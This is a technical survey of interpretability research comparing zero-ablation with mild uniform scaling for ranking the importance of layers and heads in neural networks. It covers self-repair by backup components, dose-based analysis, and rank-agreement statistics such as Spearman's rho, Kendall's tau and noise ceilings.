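A better reference value does not correct for compensation, also called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation by measuring each layer's importance in two ways. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. One measure was the direct contribution of an attention or feed-forward part to the model's raw score for its top answer. The other was how much that score fell when they replaced the part's output with its output for other prompts.

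Replacing a layer's output should lower the answer's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the change can also disrupt later layers that use that output. McGrath and colleagues found that the score fell by less than this for most prompts and layers. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Several late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The model was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a network to develop backups.

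Compensation by later components can make an important layer look unimportant. If attention layer 18 adds 3 to the answer's score and later components restore 2 when it is removed, the ablation score is 1. McGrath and colleagues always replaced a layer's whole output, so their results cannot show how much of it must be removed before compensation starts.

### Removing three heads by quarters

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the start of the compensation in GPT-2 small, on the same Mary and John task. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output and eight backup heads that can do the same. The measure is the margin, the raw score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

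Zeroing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, although their direct contribution had been 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39. Together these increases offset about 90% of the main heads' direct contribution. To check that the backups caused part of the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the total loss was about three times as large as in the ordinary ablation.

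They then scaled down the outputs of the three main heads in steps of a quarter. Their α is the fraction removed, so they multiplied each output by s = 1 − α.

| Output factor s | Fraction removed | Margin | Size of backup outputs | Size of random heads' outputs | Margin lost by also removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
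| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

As the main heads' output is reduced, the backups' outputs grow by almost the same amount at each step, and so does the damage from removing a backup. Removing a quarter of the main heads' output already produces a quarter of the full response. Scaling all of a layer's parameters by 0.9 removes a similar share of that layer's output.

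The margin falls more over the first quarter of the removal (0.081) than over the last (0.041). Extrapolating from the first quarter to full removal predicts a loss of 0.32, but the measured loss was 0.23. Extrapolating from a mild test would thus overstate the effect of removing these heads, the opposite of Wietrzykowski's result for nine SmolLM2 layers. The steady growth of the backups does not explain this nonlinearity, because an offset that grows in proportion to the loss would keep the decline linear.

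Normalization causes some compensation, which must grow gradually as a component is scaled down. Suppose a residual vector has two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Normalizing the vector to length 1 gives the longer part length 0.8. If the shorter part is removed, normalization stretches the longer part to length 1, an increase of 25%. The increase is 17% if the shorter part is halved and 3.6% if it is multiplied by 0.9. Gong and colleagues tested how much this effect contributes by holding the normalization at its original scale. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their measured importance, so most of the response comes from something else.

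The study also shows that ablating components one at a time can rank them badly when backups exist. Gong and colleagues ranked 141 heads by the effect of zeroing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Mean ablation raised this to 75% and resampling to 69%. They then ranked each head by how much its ablation effect grew once the three main heads were removed. With this ranking, the backup came out higher 94% to 97% of the time across all the reference values.

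### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that most of what looks like repair is already happening in the intact model. Some components constantly oppose a signal, and when an ablation weakens the signal, their opposition weakens too. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged paired statements true or false. The statements in each pair differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

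Ahmad and colleagues place every change to such a neuron on one axis. Let a be its activation on the prompt in question and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. With m for their average and Δ = a′ − a for their difference, setting the activation to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

λ is 1 for the intact model, −1 for the partner's activation, and 0 for the midpoint, which does not distinguish the two prompts. If the neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on its partner, then m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zeroing the neuron gives λ = 2 × 2/(−2) = −2, and halving it gives v = 1.5 and λ = 2 × 0.5/(−2) = −0.5. If the activations are 3 and −1, then m = 1 and Δ = −4, so zeroing gives λ = −0.5 and halving gives λ = +0.25.

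| Activation on this prompt | Activation on the partner | Dose at factor 0.9 | Dose at factor 0.5 | Dose at factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The same factor therefore delivers different doses to different neurons. In the first row, halving already takes the neuron past the midpoint, and zeroing takes it well past the partner's value. In the second row, halving leaves part of the original signal in place. The third row is the partner prompt of the first. There, shrinking the activation moves it further from the other prompt's value, so the ablation exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. In general, scaling an activation by s gives

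λ = 1 − (1 − s) · 2a/(a − a′),

and the dose is largest for neurons that are strongly active but barely distinguish the two prompts.

Other reference values have the same problem. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose reached a size of 5.1 for single pairs with a small difference. When resampling from such a set, about half the replacements come from statements with the same answer and change almost nothing, while the rest amount to a full swap.

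The main experiment measured how much 81 downstream components, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict at different doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. For 68 of the 81 components, the slope was reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these had a negative slope, so they contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened, and 16 had a positive one. A component with own = 1 and γ = −0.5, for instance, contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 0.65 at λ = 0.7 and 1.25 at λ = −0.5.

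Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The error would have been much larger if a backup had stayed inactive until the signal was nearly gone. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response examined. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the task with Mary and John also followed a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

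Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight-line response only between −1 and 1, and the response levels off below −1. Zeroing a neuron with activations of 3 and 1 falls outside that range, while halving its activations or scaling them by 0.9 does not. They also chose the components for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of negative slopes may not be typical. Their results do not rule out that other components switch on only after an ablation.

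### What graded compensation does to mild scaling

Evidence from both 2026 studies suggests that later components start compensating at even the smallest reduction in a layer's output, so compensation affects mild scaling too. If it began only when the layer was nearly removed, mild scaling would have a clear advantage, because a factor of 0.9 would measure the layer's contribution without compensation. The slope of the response curve at factor 1 also includes compensation, because backpropagation carries the effect of a change through all later components.

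Compensation that grows in proportion to the loss cannot by itself make the two tests disagree. Suppose that removing a layer would directly cost d, that partial removal costs a proportional share, and that later components offset a fixed fraction c of whatever is lost. The score at output factor s is then

(1 − s)(1 − c)d,

and every layer's score at 0.9 is a tenth of its score at 0. The rankings are identical, even if both are misleading. The outcome changes if a backup has a threshold, as in this invented comparison:

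| Layer | Direct cost d | Compensation | Score at s = 0.9 | Score at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gradual backup | 1 | 90% of any loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| A, backup with a threshold | 1 | None at 0.9, 90% at 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 20% of any loss | 0.04 | 0.40 |

If the backup compensates gradually, mild scaling and zeroing both rank B above A, although A contributes twice as much. If the backup starts only past a threshold, mild scaling ranks A first and zeroing ranks B first. Disagreement between the tests could therefore indicate a backup with a threshold, but agreement does not rule out backups.

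When a backup compensates fully for a component, neither zero-ablation nor scaling of one component at a time detects that either matters. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the main path and b is the backup. Both equal 1 in the intact model, so the output is 1. If q falls to 0.9, the backup supplies the missing 0.1, and if q falls to 0, it supplies everything. The output stays at 1 when either path is scaled or removed alone, but falls to 0 when both are removed. Only an experiment that removes them together can show that either matters. For the 30 layers of SmolLM2, testing every pair would take 435 ablations.

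Both 2026 studies scale the activations or outputs of attention heads and neurons, not the parameters of whole layers, and both use tasks with a one-word answer. Scaling a whole layer's parameters weakens all its heads and its feed-forward part together, and also flattens the attention patterns. Compensation could be larger in that case, because more components have lost part of their input, or it could reach its limit sooner. McGrath and colleagues replaced whole attention parts and recorded how every later part responded, but they tested only full replacement. Repeating those recordings with a layer's parameters scaled by 0.9 and 0.5 would show whether compensation for whole layers is also gradual.

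## Experiments that tried both zeroing and scaling

No published study appears to rank every layer of a network by both zero-ablation and uniform scaling. In one of the nearest experiments, halving and zeroing single image filters gave closely matching scores. In another, scaling nine layers of SmolLM2 together by 0.9 did little harm, while zeroing them destroyed the model's performance. In a third, weakening one layer of a Llama model slightly raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions, and so did removing it.

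### Halving and zeroing image filters

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They studied a ResNet-18, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. It has 2,306 convolution filters, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. They zeroed a random tenth of the filters and recorded each test image's margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class. They repeated this 50,000 times. For each image, they then used linear regression to give every filter a score, so that the sum of the intact filters' scores predicts the margin. For new random subsets of the same size, the predicted and measured margins had an average correlation of 0.74.

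In an appendix, Shah and colleagues halved the filters' outputs instead of zeroing them. The scores from halving predicted its effects with an average correlation above 0.75 for most subset sizes between 1% and 40% of the filters. These scores also predicted the effects of zeroing, and had a high cosine similarity to the scores from zeroing. They conclude that halving and zeroing change the network's outputs "in a similar manner".

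This experiment is the best evidence that the two tests can agree, but at least two of its features favour agreement and don't carry over to whole layers of a transformer. First, a filter applies its weights only once, so halving the weights halves the output. Unequal exponents and flattened attention complicate the scaling of a transformer layer. Second, each filter is one of 2,306 and changes the margin only a little, so its response curve can bend only slightly.

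The third is the averaging over random subsets. Suppose the margin depends on the filters' output factors sᵢ through separate terms and pairwise interactions:

margin = Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

A filter's regression score is approximately the average change in the margin when that filter goes from ablated to intact while the others vary at random. With a tenth of the filters zeroed, the others have an average factor of 0.9. With a tenth halved, the average is 0.95. The scores for filter i are then about

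- zeroing: aᵢ + 0.9 Σⱼ bᵢⱼ
- halving: ½(aᵢ + 0.95 Σⱼ bᵢⱼ)

The factor of ½ doesn't affect cosine similarity, and 0.9 is close to 0.95, so the two sets of scores nearly match even if the filters interact strongly in pairs.

Scaling a whole layer changes all its parts together, so the full effect of their interactions is included. For example, suppose that multiplying a layer's output by s reduces the margin by p(1 − s) + q(1 − s²), where the q term comes from interactions within the layer. A layer with p = 1 and q = 0 loses 0.5 when halved and 1 when zeroed. A layer with p = 0 and q = 0.8 loses 0.6 when halved and 0.8 when zeroed. The second layer therefore ranks higher than the first under halving but lower under zeroing, even though the only interactions are pairwise, the kind that averaging made harmless for the filters.

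Two sets of scores can also have a high cosine similarity but rank the filters differently, because the largest scores dominate the measure. If three filters score 10, 1 and 0.5 under zeroing and 10, 0.5 and 1 under halving, the cosine similarity is 0.998, even though the second and third filters swap ranks.

The fitted scores also differ from ordinary ablation scores. Shah and colleagues zeroed each of 22,720 filters alone in a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and used the results to predict the effect of zeroing 5% of them together. The predictions correlated at 0.34 with the measured margins, compared with 0.65 for the fitted scores. Multiplying each filter's parameters by their gradient, which gives the slope of its response curve, did no better than zeroing filters one at a time. The agreement between halving and zeroing is therefore a result about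 averages over many partly damaged networks, and it does not establish how well the two would agree if only one filter were changed.

In earlier work on pruning, Molchanov and colleagues compared the absolute slope for single feature maps, the outputs of individual filters, with the measured effect of removing them. Across the 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the correlation between the two rankings within a layer ranged from 0.54 to 0.95 and averaged 0.73. The slope is a more extreme test than halving because it describes an infinitesimal change. Even so, the result suggests that a component's small size does not guarantee a close match between scaling and removing it.

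### Nine SmolLM2 layers scaled together

When Wietrzykowski scaled nine SmolLM2 layers together, the factors included 0.7 and 0.5 as well as 0.9 and 0. The table converts the reported perplexities to losses:

| α | Perplexity | Loss | Rise in loss | Share of the rise at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.60 | 3.12 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 26.95 | 3.29 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 928.22 | 6.83 | 3.72 | 28% |
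| 0.5 | 86,505 | 11.37 | 8.25 | 61% |
| 0 | 15,509,465 | 16.56 | 13.44 | 100% |

These layers look nearly dispensable when scaled by 0.9, but scaling them by 0.7 removes most of the model's ability to predict text. The result of a "mild scaling" test therefore depends on the factor used, even when both factors sound moderate.

The paper's percentages are less reliable than its perplexities because they use two different baselines. Wietrzykowski gives the perplexity increase at 0.9 as 19% in one place and 49% in another. The 19% figure follows from the stated baseline of 22.60, but the 49% figure and the percentages for stronger scaling imply a baseline of about 18.1. With the lower baseline, the loss at 0.9 rises by 0.40 instead of 0.18, which is 3% of the rise at zero instead of 1%. Both are far below the 10% that a linear response would give.

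Each further unit of output removed raises the loss by more than the last, all the way to zero, even though the curve appears to flatten below a scaling factor of 0.5. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the loss by 4.5, while going from 0.5 to 0, a step two and a half times as long, raises it by only 5.2. The second rise is small for its step because little output is left to remove at 0.5. Using the approximate exponents for scaled matrices, the feed-forward parts have lost about 66% of their output at 0.7 and 87.5% at 0.5. Removing the last eighth of the feed-forward output and roughly the last quarter of the attention output therefore accounts for 39% of the total rise in loss.

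The largest losses are also hard to interpret as lost ability. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 49,000. The damaged model's perplexity is already higher than that at α = 0.5, and more than 300 times as high at α = 0. In this range, further increases in loss mainly reflect how confident the model is in its wrong predictions.

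### Why "redundant" layers caused so much damage

The test that had marked the nine layers as redundant replaced a layer's weights with the average of the weights in the layers before and after it. If perplexity hardly changed, the layer counted as redundant.

Nine layers have this label in the published results, including the network's first and last layers. The averaging formula does not apply to those two because each has only one neighbour. Their listed damage is exactly 0.0%, which suggests that the test left them unchanged. If the scaling experiment used these nine layers, it zeroed two layers whose importance nobody had measured.

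A separate experiment gives reason to doubt that both are redundant. Wietrzykowski added random noise to one layer at a time, with a standard deviation half that of the layer's weights. The results for some of the layers, numbered from 0 to 29, were:

| Layer | Damage from averaging the neighbours | Perplexity after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 38.6 |
| 3 | 13.4% | 27.3 |
| 11 | 63,419.2% | 4,323.4 |
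| 14 | 5.0% | 19.4 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 24 | 115.2% | 26.8 |
| 29 | 0.0% | 1,289.2 |

Noise in the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289.2, more than in any other layer in the table except layer 11. The first and last layers may therefore have caused much of the damage in the scaling experiment. This explanation fits an entry labelled as zeroing two layers, which gives a perplexity of 969,198. The rise in loss for that entry is 79% of the rise from zeroing all nine layers.

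The table also shows two interventions giving different results for individual layers. Averaging the neighbours makes layer 24 look much more important than layer 3, whereas noise gives them almost the same perplexity, with layer 3 slightly higher. Neither intervention is zeroing or uniform scaling, but both tests used the same model and the same ten sentences.

Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because the model seemed to do better when they were disturbed. Adding noise to them gave perplexities of 19.4 and 18.5, which are below the stated baseline of 22.60 but slightly above the baseline of about 18.1 that most of the percentages imply. The noise test therefore does not establish whether these layers help or hurt the model.

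The effect of editing several layers together cannot be divided among the individual layers afterwards. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a Llama model. The intervention weakens or deletes one end of each weight matrix's spectrum, the list of strengths with which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Editing each of nine neighbouring layers alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 21.2 percentage points. These drops add up to 99.5 points, but editing all nine layers together lowered accuracy by 34.3 points. In SmolLM2, the damage from editing layers together could be larger or smaller than the sum of the damage from editing each one alone.

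### Fading out one layer

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, removed whole layers and also reduced a single layer's contribution in steps. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematical problems, then applied TALE, which repeatedly removes the layer whose removal raises accuracy most and stops when no removal helps. On MATH500, which is close to the fine-tuning material, the model scored 87.5% and removing any one layer failed to improve that score. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, which they treat as unfamiliar material, removing several layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

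They then restored the full model, chose one of the removed layers, and multiplied its contribution to the residual path by s. In both Llama and SmolLM2, setting s = 0 has the same effect as zero-ablation.

| Output factor s | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 99 |
| 0.8 | 37.4% | 101 |
| 0.6 | 37.0% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 37.8% | 102 |
| 0.2 | 37.8% | 102 |
| 0 | 38.9% | 105 |

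The last column is a reconstruction. Sharma and colleagues call the test only MMLU, but elsewhere they give the same 36.7% baseline for its high-school mathematics section. That section has 270 questions, and each of the six accuracies matches a whole number of correct answers out of 270.

Accuracy rises almost steadily as the layer is scaled down to zero. The layer's importance score, defined as accuracy lost, is −0.7 points at s = 0.8 and −2.2 points at s = 0, so partial reduction and full removal give scores of the same sign. Sharma and colleagues take the gradual rise as evidence that the size of the layer's contribution causes the harm, since the layer is still present at every step before the last.

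However, this evidence is weak. Accuracy rose by only six questions in total and dipped once, by one question. With 270 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 37% is about 3 percentage points. The comparison is more precise than that because every step used the same questions, but how much more depends on how many answers changed in each direction. A gain at s = 0 is also less surprising because TALE had selected this layer on the grounds that removing it helped on this kind of question.

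The result here depended more on the choice of questions than on the scaling factor. On MMLU mathematics, weakening the layer and removing it both appeared to help. On MATH500, removing this layer did not improve the score, and neither did removing any other layer. A comparison that scales layers on one set of questions and zeroes them on another could therefore produce opposite results solely because the questions differ.

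In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) give a clearer example of zeroing and scaling agreeing in sign, though in a deliberately damaged model. They flipped a single bit in the weights of Llama 3.2 3B, which lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%. To find the damaged layer without a clean copy of the model, they scaled each layer's contribution in turn by eight factors between 0.6 and 1.4. The loss fell when they weakened the damaged layer and rose sharply when they strengthened it, but changed much less when they scaled healthy layers. Removing the damaged layer's contribution altogether raised accuracy to 51%, an improvement that mild scaling had correctly predicted.

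The recovery figure also gives an ordinary zero-ablation score. Removing the damaged layer also removes the effect of its flipped bit, so the model behaves like an intact model without that layer. Removing the undamaged layer would therefore have lowered accuracy by 10 points, from 61% to 51%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives a drop of 13 points, from 69% before the damage to 56% after the removal.

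Karamat and colleagues chose their range of factors after a wider sweep, from 0.2 to 1.8, of one representative layer. Lowering the factor below 0.6 changed the loss little further. In the SmolLM2 experiment, by contrast, most of the damage came below 0.7, though the factors there scaled parameters instead of outputs. If every layer behaved like the one Karamat and colleagues swept, scores at s = 0.6 would be close to the zero-ablation scores, and the two rankings would largely match. One layer is too little evidence for that generalization.

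### Gradient size and the scaling slope

Gradients can substitute for mild scaling and take little compute, but only if the score uses them in the right way. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient size with ablation in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward part, for a total of 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers. Ye tested the models on longer lists, at a length where they got between 20% and 75% right.

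For every component, Ye measured the average length of the gradient over 50 batches of lists. The ablation score was the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. Over ten training runs, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.73 for reversing and 0.32 for sorting. For sorting, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73 across runs with the same task and design.

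These correlations look like a test of mild scaling against removal, but Ye used only the length of the gradient, whereas the slope of a response curve is the inner product of the weights and the gradient. Take two components that both have weights (3, 4):

| Gradient | Gradient length | Scaling slope |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first component looks five times as important as the second when measured by gradient length, although its scaling slope is zero. Following its gradient would rotate the weights, while scaling only changes their size. Scaling a head's value matrix up and its output matrix down by the same factor also changes the gradient length but not the slope.

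Ye could have found the slope for each component's output, apart from any biases, by multiplying the gradients by the matching weights and averaging the signed results. This would have worked because of the matrices the gradients covered. For each attention head, they covered the value matrix, and scaling that matrix scales the head's output without changing its attention pattern. For each feed-forward part, they covered the last matrix.

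Ye's two scores also differ in other ways. The gradient describes the loss, whereas the ablation score counts completely correct lists, and the ablation uses an average instead of zero as its reference value. Any of these differences could lower the correlation. The study shows that gradient length can be a poor predictor of the effect of removal, but it does not settle whether mild scaling would predict it better.

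The pruning experiments are narrower than Ye's general claims about them. Ye calls components "Hidden Heroes" if they rank much higher by ablation than by gradient. In one sorting run, removing two of them lowered accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation raised it to 68.5%. Part of this contrast follows from the definition, since Hidden Heroes already rank high by ablation. This run also had the lowest correlation of the ten.

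Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023), in *SAfER*, tested gradient scores on whole layers. They trained thousands of small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, disturbed one layer at a time, and ranked the layers by the effect. One type of disturbance set a random share of a layer's weights (0–100%) to zero. They checked how often a score calculated from the undisturbed network gave exactly this order.

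In plain sequential networks, the product of weight and gradient recovered the exact order in 76% of cases, compared with 25% for weight size alone. Gradients collected while the weights shrank towards zero recovered it in 59%, even though that method is meant to cope with large changes. No method was reliable for transformers.

The 76% is encouraging for local scores, but it does not measure how well uniform scaling ranks layers. Each layer's score was the largest single product of a weight and its gradient, whereas the slope of the response curve is the sum of all these products in the layer. In a plain ReLU chain without biases, that sum is the same for every layer, so it could not have ranked them. The networks also had only two to six layers or blocks, so some of the successes may be due to chance, since a random guess orders two layers correctly half the time.

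### The missing comparison

Several studies did half of the missing experiment. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B so that each attention and feed-forward part runs twice per step, as in a numerical method for solving differential equations. They then scaled the parameters of each part separately, one layer at a time, throughout both models. For most parts, the loss on 1,000 training examples was lowest at a scaling factor near 1. They wanted to know whether the trained weights still suited the changed models, so they compared the factors that gave the lowest loss and did not rank the layers.

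Karamat and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison, because they scaled every layer of an intact Llama 3.2 3B as well as of the damaged versions. One more run per layer, with the scaling factor set to zero, would have let them rank the layers by zero-ablation too. For Llama 3.1 8B, Nepal and colleagues zeroed the layers one at a time, and Karamat and colleagues scaled them. But the zeroing used intact models, the scaling used damaged 8-bit ones, and the test questions differed, so comparing the two sets of scores would not isolate the effect of zeroing rather than scaling.

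Other studies apply both kinds of intervention to parts of a network other than layers. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) applies zeroing and proportional scaling to groups of weights sorted by size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares gradients for a gate on each of 1,024 attention heads with the measured effects of mean ablation. Each gradient is the slope of the head's response curve at a scaling factor of 1, so the design is close to what a comparison of layers would need.

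Other measures of layer importance have been compared in full, and they can rank layers in nearly opposite orders. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) tests language models on text with typing errors and similar faults. One measure is how far each layer's vectors move from those for the clean text. The other is how well restoring the clean vectors at that layer repairs the prediction. In the two models that passed a preliminary check, correlations between the two measures across layers ranged from −0.72 to −0.88.

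Nobody has published the same comparison for zeroing and scaling, though it would take little computation. Testing each of SmolLM2's 30 layers at factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 takes 90 evaluations, plus one for the intact model. Wietrzykowski estimates that the whole set of experiments on this model took about 45 minutes on a free GPU.

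## How to test whether two rankings agree

To test whether zero-ablation and uniform scaling agree, an experimenter must rank the same layers by both tests under the same conditions and measure how similar the rankings are. One correlation over all layers is not enough, because the first and last layers often rank high in every test and can hide disagreement about the rest, and because noise in either ranking limits how closely the two can agree.

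### Producing the two rankings

The model, the inputs and the performance measure have to stay fixed throughout, because a change in any of them can reorder the layers by itself. Loss is usually the best measure, since it registers changes too small to alter an answer. For SmolLM2-135M, 1,000 passages of a few hundred tokens each would be a reasonable start, and the procedure could be:

1. Save a copy of the parameters and record the intact model's loss on each passage.
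2. Choose which parameters to scale, for example a layer's seven matrices but not its gains, and keep to that choice.
3. Multiply the chosen parameters of one layer by α, record the loss on each passage, and restore the saved copy.
4. Do this for every layer at α = 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.
5. Repeat the nonzero factors with the output factor s in place of α.
6. For each layer and factor, average the losses, subtract the intact model's loss, and rank the layers separately at each factor.

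This takes 271 evaluations: 150 for the parameter factors, 120 for the output factors and one for the intact model. Step 5 is included because the same α shrinks some layers' outputs more than others, while the same s shrinks them all equally. Recording the loss for each passage, and not just the average, lets you check the noise later without rerunning the model.

Testing several scaling factors is better than testing one because the ranking may change gradually or all at once. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend testing a range of values for a related problem. They added noise to the input of GPT-2 small to find the connections that matter to a task, and found different connections as they varied the noise level from 0.01 to 5. Using a factor of 1.1 as well as 0.9 helps separate the slope of each response curve from its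 curvature.

Two checks catch most programming errors. At α = 1 the loss must equal the intact model's loss exactly, and at α = 0 it must match the loss with the layer skipped, at least in a model like SmolLM2. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an error in an existing program for zeroing single attention heads in GPT-2 small. The program zeroed part of the attention output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads. Its ranking of the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.11 with the corrected ranking, and the two top fives had no head in common. Making this mistake in one of two tests would produce a large but false disagreement between them.

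### Three measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares each layer's place in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a layer's two places and n is the number of layers, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of layers. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and

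τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. A τ of 0.5 means that the two rankings order 75% of layer pairs the same way. A simpler measure, top-k overlap, is the share of the top k layers in one ranking that are also in the top k of the other.

Take an invented network with eight layers, where 1 is the most important place:

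| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place by zeroing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Place by scaling | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Difference d | 0 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/504 = 0.60. Most people would call that moderate agreement. But layers 1 and 8 hold the same places in both rankings. Without them the squared differences still add up to 34, because the other six layers keep their distances from each other, but n is now 6 and ρ = 1 − 204/210 = 0.03. The other measures change in the same way:

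| Measure | All eight layers | Middle six |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Overlap of the two most important layers | 100% | 0% |
| Overlap of the two least important layers | 0% | 0% |

Both tests rank the end layers as most important, but they agree on almost nothing else. Someone removing two layers would choose 6 and 7 based on zeroing, but 3 and 5 based on scaling.

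A similar effect occurs in much longer rankings. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked the pages of English Wikipedia twice, once by how many other pages link to them and once by PageRank, a score that also counts how important the linking pages are. The top 20 pages were nearly the same in both rankings, and τ over all pages was 0.75. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, τ was 0.31.

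Each measure also has a limitation. Spearman's ρ squares the differences in rank, so one layer that moves a long way has a large effect. If a layer moves from last place to first out of eight and the others each shift down by one, ρ is 0.33, although τ is 0.50, as in the table. Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, whether it involves the two most important layers or two that hardly matter. Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top group and everything outside it. It also needs to be compared with chance, because two random rankings share k/n of their top k on average, which is 25% for the top two of eight.

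None of the three reflects the size of the scores, so it is best to report all three and plot the scores from one test against those from the other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly reports ρ, τ and rank-biased overlap when comparing methods that trace a model's output to its training data. Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps at every k and gives the most weight to the top of the ranking.

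With few layers, chance alone can produce a sizeable correlation. The ρ of two random orderings has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.38 for eight layers and 0.19 for thirty. The 0.60 in the example is only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. For the 40 attention parts of LLaMA-13B, *GatePrune* (2025) reports a ρ of 0.85 between a score computed from query and key weights alone and the rise in perplexity when each part is removed. Chance could not plausibly produce that value, but the calculation includes the end layers, which may account for some of the correlation.

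### The noise ceiling

A low correlation can also mean that one of the rankings is mostly noise. To check this, the experimenter splits the passages randomly into two halves, ranks the layers by the same test on each half, and correlates the two rankings. If the zeroing rankings from the two halves don't agree, they can't be expected to agree with a scaling ranking.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, give the necessary formulas. They measured how irrelevant text before a question changes a language model's chance of answering it correctly, and wanted to know whether the same questions affect different models. The correlation r between two halves understates the reliability of the full data, because each half contains only half the measurements. The reliability of the full data is approximately

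R = 2r / (1 + r).

Noise multiplies the true correlation between two measures by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. This factor is the noise ceiling. Suppose zeroing has a half-to-half correlation of 0.95 and mild scaling has one of 0.60. Their reliabilities are 0.97 and 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.80 would mean that the two tests agree about as well as they can given the noise. An observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.35, so noise alone could not explain the disagreement. The formulas assume ordinary correlations and independent errors, so they are only a guide for ranks.

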